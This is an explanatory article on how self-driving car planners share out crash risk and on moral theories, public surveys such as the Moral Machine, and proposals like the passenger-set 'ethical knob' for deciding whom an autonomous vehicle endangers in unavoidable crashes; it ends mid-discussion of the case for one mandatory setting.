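# Moral decision frameworks for self-driving cars beyond selfish and utilitarian driving

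## What a self-driving car decides when a crash cannot be avoided

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is driven entirely by software, at least within set conditions such as a mapped part of a city. AVs already carry paying passengers as driverless taxis. Occasionally, an AV will face a dilemma situation, in which every available action carries expected harm to someone. For example, a child might run out from between parked cars when the AV is too close to stop and a cyclist occupies the only space it could swerve into. A human driver would mostly react on instinct, but engineers wrote or trained the AV's software long before, so people had time to consider who should bear the danger.

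Much of the debate about that choice has compared two policies. A selfish policy minimises danger to the car's own passengers, regardless of harm to others (some papers also count damage to the vehicle). A utilitarian policy minimises total expected harm and counts everyone equally. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2016) asked survey participants about both policies in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, and the contrast has shaped the discussion since. Philosophers, engineers and lawmakers have proposed many alternatives, partly because they worry that a car built on one moral theory could make outcomes worse. All of these proposals must be implemented in the same piece of software, so it helps to know how that software works.

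### How a planner picks a path

A self-driving car's trajectory planner generates possible paths for the next few seconds and picks one. A common design samples paths by marking target points along the road ahead and drawing smooth curves to each from the car's current position. *Waypoints Matter* (Barbera, Artuñedo and Villagra, 2026) tested a planner limited to 4,000 candidate curves over a 60-metre stretch of road. With evenly spaced targets, an average of 400 to 711 of the 4,000 curves were usable, depending on the spacing, and from some starting positions none were.

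The planner then prunes the set. It drops curves that the car could not physically follow and curves that run into an obstacle. Each survivor gets a score from a cost function, a formula that boils the qualities of a path down to one number, and the planner takes the path with the lowest. The cost function is "user-defined", in the words of *RACP* (2024), a planning framework of this type: engineers decide what goes into it and how much each ingredient weighs. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, list three usual ingredients. Mobility rewards getting to the destination quickly, safety penalises danger, and comfort penalises hard acceleration and jerky movement. In its simplest form the formula is a weighted sum:

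cost of a path = risk cost + mobility cost + comfort cost

The car follows the best-scoring path for a single time step, a fraction of a second, and then the planner starts again from new sensor data. A swerve is therefore a series of small choices rather than a single decision, and each choice is the one that scored best when the planner made it.

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which two planners each propose a path, one using hand-written rules and the other a trained neural network. The system checks both paths and rejects any on which it predicts, within two seconds, a collision that would be the AV's fault. It then scores the remaining paths, with higher scores being better. Time to the next predicted collision has a weight of 7, progress along the route 5, and comfort 2. The system multiplies the result by factors that pull the score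 towards zero if the car would hit something, leave the road or drive against the traffic. If both paths fail the check, the car brakes hard in a straight line, and the system does not test that manoeuvre for collisions.

The collision factor equals 1 minus the largest share of the AV's own outline that another object would overlap, so a grazing contact scores close to 1 and a complete overlap scores 0. The formula doesn't account for who is inside the other outline or how badly the impact would hurt them. Taken literally, it penalises running over a pedestrian far less than a deep collision with a van. A person on foot covers only a few per cent of a car's outline, so hitting one would lower the path's score by a few per cent, while the van could remove most of it. In practice the two-second check should remove most such paths before scoring starts, and Le Large and colleagues kept the check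 simple because they were building for a benchmark rather than for public roads. The formula still ranks possible victims, though there is no sign that anyone intended it to.

In other planners, a neural network also does the scoring. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) uses a trained scorer to rate each path in a fixed set on measures such as its closeness to what human drivers did, its safety and its respect for traffic rules. The weights are then inside the network, where they are harder to read, but the car still drives the path with the highest score.

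### Why every cost function shares out risk

In most of this literature, risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to a given person. Geisslinger and colleagues measure harm on a scale from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the greatest possible injury), so a 50 per cent chance of a collision with harm 0.4 is a risk of 0.2. They estimate harm from the speeds and masses of the two parties, the angle of impact and the part of the vehicle that is hit, and they deliberately leave out age and gender.

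Assigning numbers to the risks of driving makes some odd comparisons explicit. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, reproduces an example from a patent awarded to Google. An AV is waiting behind a large truck that blocks its view of the traffic light, and its software must decide whether to move one lane to the left for a better view. The patent multiplies the magnitude of each bad event by its probability to get a penalty. Being struck by an oncoming vehicle has a magnitude of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01 per cent, for a penalty of 2. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 per cent, for a penalty of 1. Losing the camera's present view has a magnitude of only 10 but a probability of 10 per cent, so its penalty is also 1. A tiny chance of hitting a pedestrian therefore counts as much as a moderate chance of seeing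 the road less well. Goodall cautions that the magnitudes are only illustrations, but any engineer who builds a planner this way must still assign a magnitude to hitting a pedestrian.

Even without the row, the planner would still distribute risk among road users, because any position it chose in the lane would affect someone's risk. Goodall discusses another patent, on where an AV should sit within its lane, which describes an AV in the middle lane of a motorway with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To maximise net safety, the AV moves away from the truck and towards the small car, since a crash with the small car would be less severe. This hardly matters on a single trip, but over millions of miles drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes than truck drivers, a transfer of risk that Goodall says takes place "without anyone's consent". An AV that kept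 to the exact middle of the lane would distribute risk differently, leaving equal gaps to both neighbours but exposing its own passengers to more danger from the truck.

The same goes for following distances, the room a car gives a cyclist and how early it brakes. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, conclude that any manoeuvre in everyday traffic redistributes risk, and that manufacturers may build in one approach or another "either consciously or unconsciously". Even a planner with no risk term redistributes risk, because it chooses paths for speed and comfort, and the danger falls on whoever is near them.

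An instruction to "minimise risk" can hide a choice of this sort, because it leaves open whose risk the planner should minimise. Most published planners estimate risk only from the AV's perspective, according to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026). Other road users may face very different risks. In a collision between a car and a bicycle, the cyclist risks far greater harm, and an overtaking AV that cuts in from another driver's blind spot may estimate little risk where the other driver would perceive a lot. Tolksdorf and colleagues wrote three cost formulas to test how much the choice of perspective matters. The egoistic formula averages the collision risks from the AV's perspective, the altruistic one averages them from the perspectives of the other road users, and the collective one takes the mean of the two.

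The researchers ran the formulas through 683 simulated scenes of turning, merging and motorway driving. Compared with the egoistic formula, the collective one raised the AV's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic formula produced the highest overall risk because it put so much of it on the AV. The simulated traffic did not react to the AV, and the researchers set by hand how well the other drivers could predict its movements, so the percentages should not be taken as forecasts for real roads. Still, a planner designed to minimise only the AV's own risk may miss large reductions in risk to others that would add little risk for its passengers.

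The familiar selfish and utilitarian policies are both easy to write as cost functions. The cost of a path is only the risk to the passengers under the selfish policy, and the equally weighted sum of the risks to everyone under the utilitarian policy.

### The trolley problem and four kinds of moral theory

The philosophical debate goes back to the trolley problem, a thought experiment that Philippa Foot published in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later named and extended. A runaway tram is heading for five people, and someone can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one person instead. Most people approve of turning it. Most of the same people disapprove of pushing a large man off a bridge to stop the tram, though the same number of people would live and die. Philosophers compare such cases to find out what matters besides the number of lives saved. In Goodall's version for cars,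 a child runs into the road just before a tunnel, and the AV must either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its occupant.

Goodall lists the trolley problem's faults as a model of driving: it allows only two options, their outcomes are certain, the car has perfect knowledge of its surroundings, and hardly any driver will ever face such a choice. Real software handles estimates like "90 per cent confident that there is a pedestrian on the pavement, 70 per cent likely to step out". Goodall still uses the trolley problem as a stress test. Suppose an AV must maximise overall safety and cannot avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists. It will always hit the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive, and many people would call that unfair. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) defends the thought experiment more broadly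 and rejects four arguments for ignoring it, including the argument that such cases will not happen.

People's verdicts on these cases tend to follow one of a few families of moral theory. One is consequentialism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines as the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. Utilitarianism, the best-known version, adds up the good and bad effects on everyone and gives each person equal weight. Classic utilitarians judged acts by their actual consequences, but a planner can only use the consequences it expects. Krügel and Uhl point out that a utilitarian need not simply multiply probabilities by deaths to decide whether a one-in-two risk of one death is better than a one-in-three risk of two. The AV literature, however, usually assumes that a utilitarian policy multiplies in this way and adds up the results.

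Deontology holds that some choices are wrong however good their effects. Many deontologists also distinguish between doing harm and allowing it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Deontological Ethics*, 2007). This distinction could count against a car swerving into somebody it would otherwise have missed. But it does not settle every case, since some deontologists permit turning the tram because they think this only redirects an existing threat.

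Virtue ethics starts from character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) gives the example of helping a person in need. A utilitarian would help because it does the most good, and a deontologist would help because a moral rule requires it. A virtue ethicist would point out that helping is charitable or benevolent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* uses the term narrowly to mean T. M. Scanlon's view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. Each person objects on their own behalf, so many people's small complaints cannot together outweigh one person's large complaint. John Rawls, who worked in the wider social contract tradition, asked instead which principles people would choose without knowing who they would be.

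A decision rule that rests on just one of these theories is a single-theory algorithm. The utilitarian policy is the plainest example.

### One emergency with fixed numbers

Rules of this kind are easier to compare when they are applied to the same crash. An AV is carrying one passenger, P. Two pedestrians, A and B, are crossing the road against the signal, and the AV is too close to stop. A bystander, C, is standing on the pavement. The AV can brake in its lane, swerve onto the pavement or swerve into a barrier. Each entry in the table is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to that person, on the scale from 0 to 1. The numbers are invented.

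| Option | Passenger P | Pedestrian A | Pedestrian B | Bystander C | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Swerve onto pavement | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Swerve into barrier | 1.0 × 0.35 = 0.35 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0 | 0.75 |

The selfish policy uses only P's column. The passenger's risk is 0.01 if the car brakes in its lane, 0.02 on the pavement and 0.35 at the barrier, so the car brakes in its lane and probably hits A and B. P would have been almost as safe on the pavement, but a selfish rule acts on any difference in P's risk, however small. It would pick the same option if there were ten people on the crossing.

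The utilitarian policy uses the last column. The value is 0.91 for braking, 0.75 for the barrier and 0.62 for the pavement, so the car swerves onto the pavement. This endangers C, who was not in the road and would have been safe if the car had braked. Neither calculation includes the fact that A and B were crossing against the signal. Some of the rules that later sections apply to the same table do take account of such facts.

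The utilitarian choice is also easily changed. If the harm to C rises from 0.8 to 1.0, the pavement's total rises to 0.77 and the barrier becomes the best option. C is then out of danger, while P carries a risk of 0.35 and A and B carry 0.20 each. If B is absent, the totals are 0.46 for braking, 0.62 for the pavement and 0.55 for the barrier, so the utilitarian car brakes in its lane, as the selfish one does. A real AV would have to estimate all these quantities within a fraction of a second from imperfect sensor data, and a modest error in one of them could change who gets hit.

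A more basic objection to the table comes from Davnall (2019), who argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that braking in a straight line is always the least risky response, because of how tyres grip and how little information the car has. If that is right, no real emergency would produce figures that make a swerve less risky than braking, and the two policies would disagree far less often than people in the debate assume. The worked emergency depends on the stipulation that a swerve can carry less total risk. A planner with a fallback like the one in *Mosaic* would probably brake in its lane here too, once every other proposal had failed the collision check. It would then hit the same two people as the selfish car, even though it has no rule that favours P.

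## Surveys of what people want the car to do

In the worked emergency, the selfish car probably hits the two pedestrians and the utilitarian car endangers the bystander. Calculating these outcomes doesn't settle which car anyone should build, so psychologists have asked the public. Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys between June and November 2015. Their 1,928 participants all lived in the United States and came from Mechanical Turk, an Amazon marketplace where people do small tasks for money. Each was paid 25 cents. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an easy question about the scene they had just considered, typically about a tenth of a sample.

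### Six surveys and a social dilemma

In the first survey, 182 participants considered an AV that had to kill either ten pedestrians or its only passenger, and 76 per cent thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. They also gave a rating for how engineers ought to program AVs, where 0 meant always protecting the passenger and 100 meant keeping the number of casualties as low as possible. The median rating was 85, while the median prediction of what AVs would actually do was 70.

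The second survey (451 participants) varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians and was strong for five or more. A strict utilitarian would be indifferent between saving one passenger and saving one pedestrian, so the 23 per cent figure suggests that participants considered more than the number of deaths. They could have felt loyalty to the passenger or been reluctant to make the car swerve.

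In the third survey, 259 participants imagined themselves in the car, in some versions with a co-worker or a family member. Even with a family member on board, they rated sacrificing the passengers above the midpoint of the morality scale. The researchers then asked how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale from 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers even if this killed 10 or 20 pedestrians, and 19 for a car that would sacrifice the participant and their relative.

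In the fourth survey, 267 participants divided 100 points among several algorithms three times, according to how moral each algorithm was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and how likely they were to buy a car that used it. An algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for likelihood of buying. An algorithm that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten people scored well on all three questions, so participants were apparently willing to buy a car that would sacrifice one person to save more, as long as they were not the one sacrificed.

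The last two surveys were about the law. In the fifth (376 participants), either a human driver or an algorithm could make the sacrifice to save one pedestrian or ten. People judged the sacrifice about equally moral whether a human or an algorithm made it, with a median of 70 out of 100. They were more willing to see the law require it of algorithms than of human drivers, but average support was below the midpoint in every version. In the sixth (393 participants), people imagined riding alone, with a family member or with their child. Even those riding alone, with ten pedestrians to save, leaned against regulation. The median likelihood of considering a purchase was 59 if the government left the cars unregulated and 21 if it required them to minimise casualties.

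Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma: everyone does better if all cooperate, but each person is tempted to leave cooperation to the others. Someone who is sometimes a passenger and sometimes a pedestrian is safer overall if every car minimises casualties, and safer still if their own car is the only exception. Governments often solve such problems by making cooperation compulsory, as with childhood vaccination. But the participants also disliked compulsion, and the researchers feared that a mandate could delay the adoption of a safer technology.

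The gap between approving and buying is large, but the participants were stating intentions about a product none of them could buy. They also compared certain death for themselves with certain death for others. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the figures reflected early public feeling about a new issue and might not last.

A later survey of 580 people supports only half of the finding. Liu and Liu (2021), in *Selfish or Utilitarian Automated Vehicles?*, found that participants saw greater benefits in selfish cars, were more willing to use them and would pay a larger premium for them. But participants judged the two cars about equally moral on what Liu and Liu call deontological evaluation, a rating of whether the car's decision, and adopting such a car, is morally right. If that holds generally, buyers of selfish cars are not acting against their consciences, and the conflict is milder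 than the 2015 surveys implied.

The rating also helped predict whether people intended to use a car, alongside the benefits and risks they perceived. Acceptance therefore seems to depend partly on whether people think the car does right, as well as on how it benefits them. But the rating can't show which duty they had in mind, and someone could call a decision right simply because it saved the most lives.

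### The Moral Machine

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan also worked on a much larger project, the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016. Visitors saw drawings of an AV with failed brakes and chose between two outcomes. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 tested gender, age, fitness, social status, species (humans or pets) and number of lives, with two dilemmas for each. In every dilemma the software also varied which group would survive if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Each group had one to five characters from a cast of 20 that included a baby, a doctor, a homeless person and a dog. These combinations gave about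 26 million possible dilemmas, far more than an ordinary survey could cover.

Because so many features varied at once, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. For every feature, they calculated how much more often people spared characters who had it than characters who didn't, averaged over everything else. People spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones, for example. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak. Almost 493,000 users also gave details such as their age, income, politics and religion, and none of these reversed any preference.

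Countries differed more. Among the 130 with at least 100 respondents, the researchers found three clusters, which they labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which is mostly Latin America plus France and territories with French ties. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. People in more economically unequal countries more strongly preferred to spare high-status characters.

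*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) collects the project's published scores for four countries. Among the 117 countries compared, the one with the weakest preference on each question scores 0 and the one with the strongest scores 1.

| Preference for sparing | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
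| Younger people | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Higher-status people | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's score of 0.00 means that its respondents had the weakest preference for saving the larger group, though they may still have had one. A carmaker that wanted to follow local opinion would nevertheless have to weigh the number of people and their ages differently in Tokyo and Chicago.

The sample is large but not necessarily representative, because visitors chose to play. Awad and colleagues describe them as probably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who would adopt AVs early, and caution policymakers against treating the data as the final word. The scenarios also made every character's age and fate certain, which they admit is technologically unrealistic. Some of the same preferences appeared in the laboratory study *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior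 of autonomous vehicles*, where 34 participants favoured humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and pedestrians over passengers.

### When people may decline to rank the victims

The Moral Machine did not let visitors answer that a car should ignore age or gender. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested whether this affected people's answers by splitting 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two groups. The first group had to say which kind of person AVs should save, and its answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The second group could also choose to treat both kinds equally. In the first group, 87.7 per cent chose to save women over men, while 97.9 per cent of the second group chose to treat men and women equally. Equal treatment was the second group's most common answer to every question except whether to save more people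 or fewer.

Awad and colleagues replied that the wording had increased support for equal treatment. The first two options mentioned that the car would kill somebody, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They argued that the third could just as accurately have read that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had already tested a version that mentioned killing in all three options. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but about 93 per cent still wanted the car to ignore gender and 85 per cent wanted it to ignore status. Lawfulness was the exception, with 53 per cent preferring to spare people who obeyed the law.

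The reply also drew on unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who had set a slider for each feature and could put it in the middle to express indifference. They still favoured the young, the larger group and the law-abiding. But the most common setting for social status was equality, even though the same users' earlier answers had favoured high-status characters. The software estimated each slider's starting position from the user's earlier answers, which may have pulled the settings towards those answers, but nearly all users moved at least one slider.

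Both sides have evidence that people want the car to save more lives and ignore status. They disagree mainly about age, where the format of the question seems to determine the result.

Even if people clearly favored equality, an engineer still wouldn't know what to program. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that impartiality only rules out certain reasons for a choice. If an AV must hit either a man or a woman, ignoring gender doesn't determine which. The car needs a further rule, such as choosing at random, alternating between staying and swerving, or staying on course. People in their survey mostly wanted impartiality, and they found staying on course the most attractive rule to combine with it. Several earlier papers had assumed that it would be random choice.

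The choice of rule matters a lot in the worked emergency. If braking in lane counts as staying on course, the impartial car brakes and probably hits A and B, as the selfish car does. If the added rule is to save the most lives, the impartial car swerves onto the pavement. A random choice among the three options gives A and B an average risk of about 0.22 each, C 0.20 and P 0.13. This spreads the risk quite evenly, but the total is 0.76, compared with 0.62 for swerving onto the pavement. The preference for sparing the law-abiding would also favour C, since A and B are crossing against the signal. All of these answers have some popular support.

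### Passengers, pedestrians and a five-second limit

Preferences also shift with the role people imagine for themselves. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) showed Americans a drawing of an AV that had to kill either one pedestrian or its one passenger. Participants imagined being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer, and had either 5 or 30 seconds to decide. Among the 609 people who kept to the timing rules, 32.4 per cent of the "passengers" chose to kill the pedestrian, compared with 22.8 per cent of the "pedestrians". The time limit had a larger effect, with 21.5 per cent choosing to kill the pedestrian when given 5 seconds and 36.5 per cent when given 30.

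People favoured their own side, but most of those who imagined being the passenger still chose their own death. That is hard to reconcile with the second survey by Bonnefon and colleagues, in which 23 per cent approved of sacrificing one passenger for one pedestrian. Both samples were American and recruited online. The results may differ because Bonnefon and colleagues asked whether the car should sacrifice its passenger, while Frank and colleagues asked people to click on one of two pictures. If such a change in the question can reverse the majority, neither figure is a safe basis for programming a car.

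Smaller details also affected people's choices. When Frank and colleagues moved the passenger from the front seat to the back, the odds that people would kill the pedestrian rather than the passenger more than doubled. Participants apparently held the person in the "driver's seat" responsible, even though the drawing had no steering wheel and the instructions said that the car drove itself. In another of the studies, people were less willing to kill a pedestrian who was crossing at a red light than one using a crossing properly. This effect only just reached statistical significance, and it was the opposite of what the researchers had expected and of what the Moral Machine results would suggest.

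The contrast was largest when a second passenger was added. Of the people who imagined being the lone pedestrian, 4.3 per cent chose to kill the pedestrian when rushed and 60 per cent did so with time to think. Groups averaged fewer than 50 people, so the exact gap is unreliable, but deliberation increased the share in every role. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* also reports that perspective strongly influences which action people prefer.

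These results matter for choosing whom to survey, because an AV policy affects people in all three roles, while a poll of prospective buyers mostly reaches people who are thinking as passengers.

### Behind a simulated wheel

Questionnaires record only what people say they would do, so some researchers have used virtual reality to observe how they act. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers. In one experiment with 40 participants, 70 per cent pushed the man off the bridge in a virtual version of the footbridge case, while only 20 per cent endorsed pushing him in a survey. For driving dilemmas, however, two studies that compared text with virtual reality found little difference, with participants in both formats saving more people and favouring the young.

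Many virtual drivers were also willing to die. In a study of 189 participants, Faulhaber and colleagues found that self-sacrifice became more common once it could save five or more people. Approval became strong at about the same number in the survey by Bonnefon and colleagues. In an experiment with only 15 participants, nobody sacrificed themselves. A virtual death doesn't harm the driver, so even the high figures are weak evidence of what people would do on a real road.

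Some experiments replaced certain death with a risk, which is closer to what a trajectory planner calculates. In one series of four, participants programmed an AV either to swerve into a wall and endanger the driver or to continue and endanger five pedestrians. They chose the wall more often when the driver's risk was low, when the pedestrians' risk was high, or when they believed that other people had chosen it. The social dilemma may therefore be weaker than it appears in surveys where the passenger is sure to die, since some people seem prepared to accept a utilitarian car if the extra danger is modest and others accept it too.

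Driving simulators add speed and a steering wheel, which makes it hard to tell a moral choice from a reflex. Samuel and colleagues gave 32 drivers two seconds, in poor visibility, to avoid five pedestrians. When the alternative was to hit one pedestrian, 43 per cent spared the five. When the alternative path was empty, only 62.5 per cent did. No moral theory recommends hitting five people when the other path is empty, so many of the drivers who hit them must have failed to see the way out or to steer in time. The 43 per cent figure therefore does not show how many drivers favour the utilitarian choice.

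Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, tried to separate reflex from choice by giving each person several scenarios. Their 31 undergraduates drove at a constant 35 miles per hour with the brakes disabled. A bus and a truck appeared in the left lane, one behind the other. Two seconds before the participant reached them, the rear vehicle pulled out into the participant's path. The researchers counted a response as utilitarian if it spared the bus, which might hold more people. Sparing the bus meant steering right when the truck pulled out and left when the bus did. The vehicles came into view four, five or seven seconds ahead.

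About 60 per cent of the responses were utilitarian, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that people generally choose to reduce harm. But the share was 80 per cent in the layout where the utilitarian choice was to swerve right and 40 per cent in the one where it was to swerve left. Participants swerved right about twice as often as left, perhaps from habit, since they were drivers in a country that drives on the right. More warning did not consistently raise the utilitarian share, which went from 44 per cent at four seconds to 74 per cent at five, then fell to 61 per cent at seven. The researchers acknowledge that participants may not have thought of the bus as full of people, because it was a city bus with no visible passengers.

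An AV has no such habit unless someone builds it in. Simulator data are useful for comparing an AV with the human driver it replaces, but they are a poor guide to what people would want the car to do after thinking about it.

### Whether a majority can make a policy right

Even if better surveys removed all these problems and found a stable majority, critics would still object that a majority preference is not a moral argument. Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the Moral Machine that makes people choose between black and white victims. The pooled answers might reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that cars should act on it. The project's actual data contain a milder case, a preference for saving high-status characters, which Awad and colleagues do not expect any policymaker to adopt. Anyone who accepts the preference for saving more lives but rejects the preference for saving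 executives over homeless people needs a reason other than how many people hold each preference.

In the main reply, Awad and colleagues argue that even if ethicists agreed on how AVs should handle dilemmas, their work would be useless if citizens rejected the solution and therefore stayed with ordinary cars. If AVs are safer than human drivers, they can save lives only if people use them. The researchers similarly argue that a government may decide to give children no priority, but it should expect a backlash the first time an AV sacrifices a child, and it will have to explain its decision.

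On this reply, public opinion limits what can work, but that doesn't show that the public is right. The reply also depends on a prediction that people will reject AVs because of their crash policy, and the evidence for that is thin. Liu and Liu found that their participants had little intention of adopting either the selfish or the utilitarian car, and suggested that general attitudes to AVs were a more pressing problem than behaviour in rare dilemmas. People may be reluctant partly because they don't want machines making the decision at all, and choosing between selfish and utilitarian software would not remove that reluctance. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, Dong, You and Li (2025) report two experiments, with 523 participants in total, in which people preferred to leave such decisions to human drivers. Bovesi, Calabretto and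 colleagues (2025) also found a preference for human decisions over those of AVs in *The autonomous vehicle dilemma*.

Taken on its own, the practical reply favours the people who can most easily reject a car. Buyers can refuse a utilitarian car, and the figures from Bonnefon and colleagues suggest many would, so a company that cared only about sales would build the selfish one. Pedestrians don't buy the car that might hit them, so they can reject it only through politics or the courts.

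Some philosophers want to use public opinion without simply following it. In *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) reviews a book in which Paulo and Kirchmair present the dispute as a dialogue between two fictional professors. One fears that surveys trivialise the issues. The other concedes that nobody should turn survey results into policy without reflection, but argues that the results still have some value. Paulo and Kirchmair want to take account of both public morality and moral theory. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes a similar "hybrid" approach, which combines lay intuitions with expert judgment.

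Hölzer complains that the book has no engineer in it, and he argues that cars should brake by default in a crash rather than take evasive action. His position is close to the stay-on-course rule that people preferred in the survey by Paulo and colleagues, though he bases it on what the technology can do.

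## Who should choose the ethics setting

Bonnefon and colleagues name three groups that could decide how an AV behaves in a dilemma: the people who buy it, the company that programs it and the government that regulates it. An ethics setting is an adjustable parameter that fixes how far the AV favours its passengers over other people. One 2017 proposal lets each passenger choose this setting, while another from the same year has the state choose one setting for everybody.

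### A knob for the passenger

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose a control that the passenger sets in advance. At the altruistic end, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people, and at the egoistic end it always does the reverse. In the impartial position, the car gives every life equal weight and minimises deaths, using a preset default or a random choice if the numbers are equal. A parent could turn the knob towards egoism with a child on board and turn it back when travelling alone.

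Real emergencies involve probabilities, so the proposal also has a continuous version. The knob's position x, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the passenger's life. The weight of anyone else's life is

y = 1 − x

The car multiplies each person's weight by their probability of death and takes the action with the lower result. Suppose a passenger sets x to 0.6, which gives their own life a weight of 0.6 and a stranger's 0.4, so they value their own life one and a half times as much. Swerving would kill the passenger with probability 0.5, while going straight would kill a pedestrian with probability 0.9. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves even though the passenger chose a mildly selfish setting. If the pedestrian's probability of death were 0.7, going straight would score 0.28 and the car would go straight, whereas an impartial car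 would swerve in both cases.

The same weights can be applied to the risks in the worked emergency. If P values their own life at less than about 0.6 times a stranger's, the car swerves into the barrier. Between about 0.6 and 30 times, it swerves onto the pavement. Above 30, it brakes in its lane and probably hits A and B. The upper threshold is 30 because braking lowers P's risk by only 0.01 compared with swerving onto the pavement, while raising everyone else's combined risk by 0.30. So C bears the danger whether P is impartial or very selfish, and most of the knob's range makes no difference to who gets hit.

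### Who answers for the setting

Contissa and colleagues designed the knob partly to move legal responsibility. They start with a human driver who did nothing to create the danger. If this driver stays on course and kills several pedestrians instead of swerving into one passer-by, the law can excuse the driver, because it treats deliberately causing a death as worse than letting one happen. If the driver stays on course because swerving would be fatal to the driver, the defence is necessity. The rules for this defence vary by country, but it generally requires a proportionate response to a present danger of serious bodily harm that the person did not cause and cannot otherwise avoid.

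A programmer has a weaker legal defence than a driver. The programmer decides long before the crash whether the car will stay on course or swerve, and either choice is equally deliberate, so the distinction between causing and allowing a death no longer helps. The programmer is also in no danger, and it is controversial whether the necessity defence covers a person who kills one stranger to save another. Contissa and colleagues conclude that no jurisdiction could justify programming a car to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger, although the law may excuse a driver who does the same.

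The knob returns the choice to the person whose life is at stake, so a passenger who chose egoism might plead necessity. That defence would exclude criminal liability, but the passenger could still owe compensation and would presumably pay more for insurance. If the passenger is safe either way and the car has to choose between two groups of strangers, the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths.

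The necessity defence is weak on timing, because the passenger turns the knob before any emergency exists, and an anticipated danger is not obviously a present one. Proportionality is also a problem. A passenger who values their own life 99 times as much as a stranger's would have the car kill a pedestrian for certain rather than accept a 2 per cent chance of dying. Contissa and colleagues question whether necessity could justify that choice. They want legislation or case law to determine how much selfishness is acceptable, and they would hold the manufacturer liable along with the passenger if the knob allowed an illegal setting.

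Once the law limits the knob, the state has already made part of the choice, and the dispute is about how much room to leave the passenger. *A genetic approach to the ethical knob* (Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up with two of the same researchers, leaves the passenger less room. In it, neural networks learn the knob's value from collisions, as a trade-off between the passenger's ethical preferences and social values.

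### The case for one mandatory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that letting people choose their own car's ethics setting would leave everyone less safe. They accept that people seem unwilling to use a car that might sacrifice them, but argue that such a car is still in people's interest, provided everyone else has one too.

*Autonomous cars*, a set of student slides by Pan (2022), gives an example from the paper they summarise. Three people travel in two cars, and each person is equally likely to be in either. In a crash where everyone in one car must die, a mandatory harm-minimising setting sacrifices the car with one occupant, so one person dies. If both cars are selfish and chance decides whose occupants die, the average is 1.5 deaths. Since nobody knows in advance who will be travelling alone, each person's chance of dying is one in three under the mandate and one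 in two without it.

Gogoll and Müller argue that owners who choose their own ethics settings would not reach the safer outcome, because they face a prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but if both inform, both get heavier sentences than if they had kept quiet.

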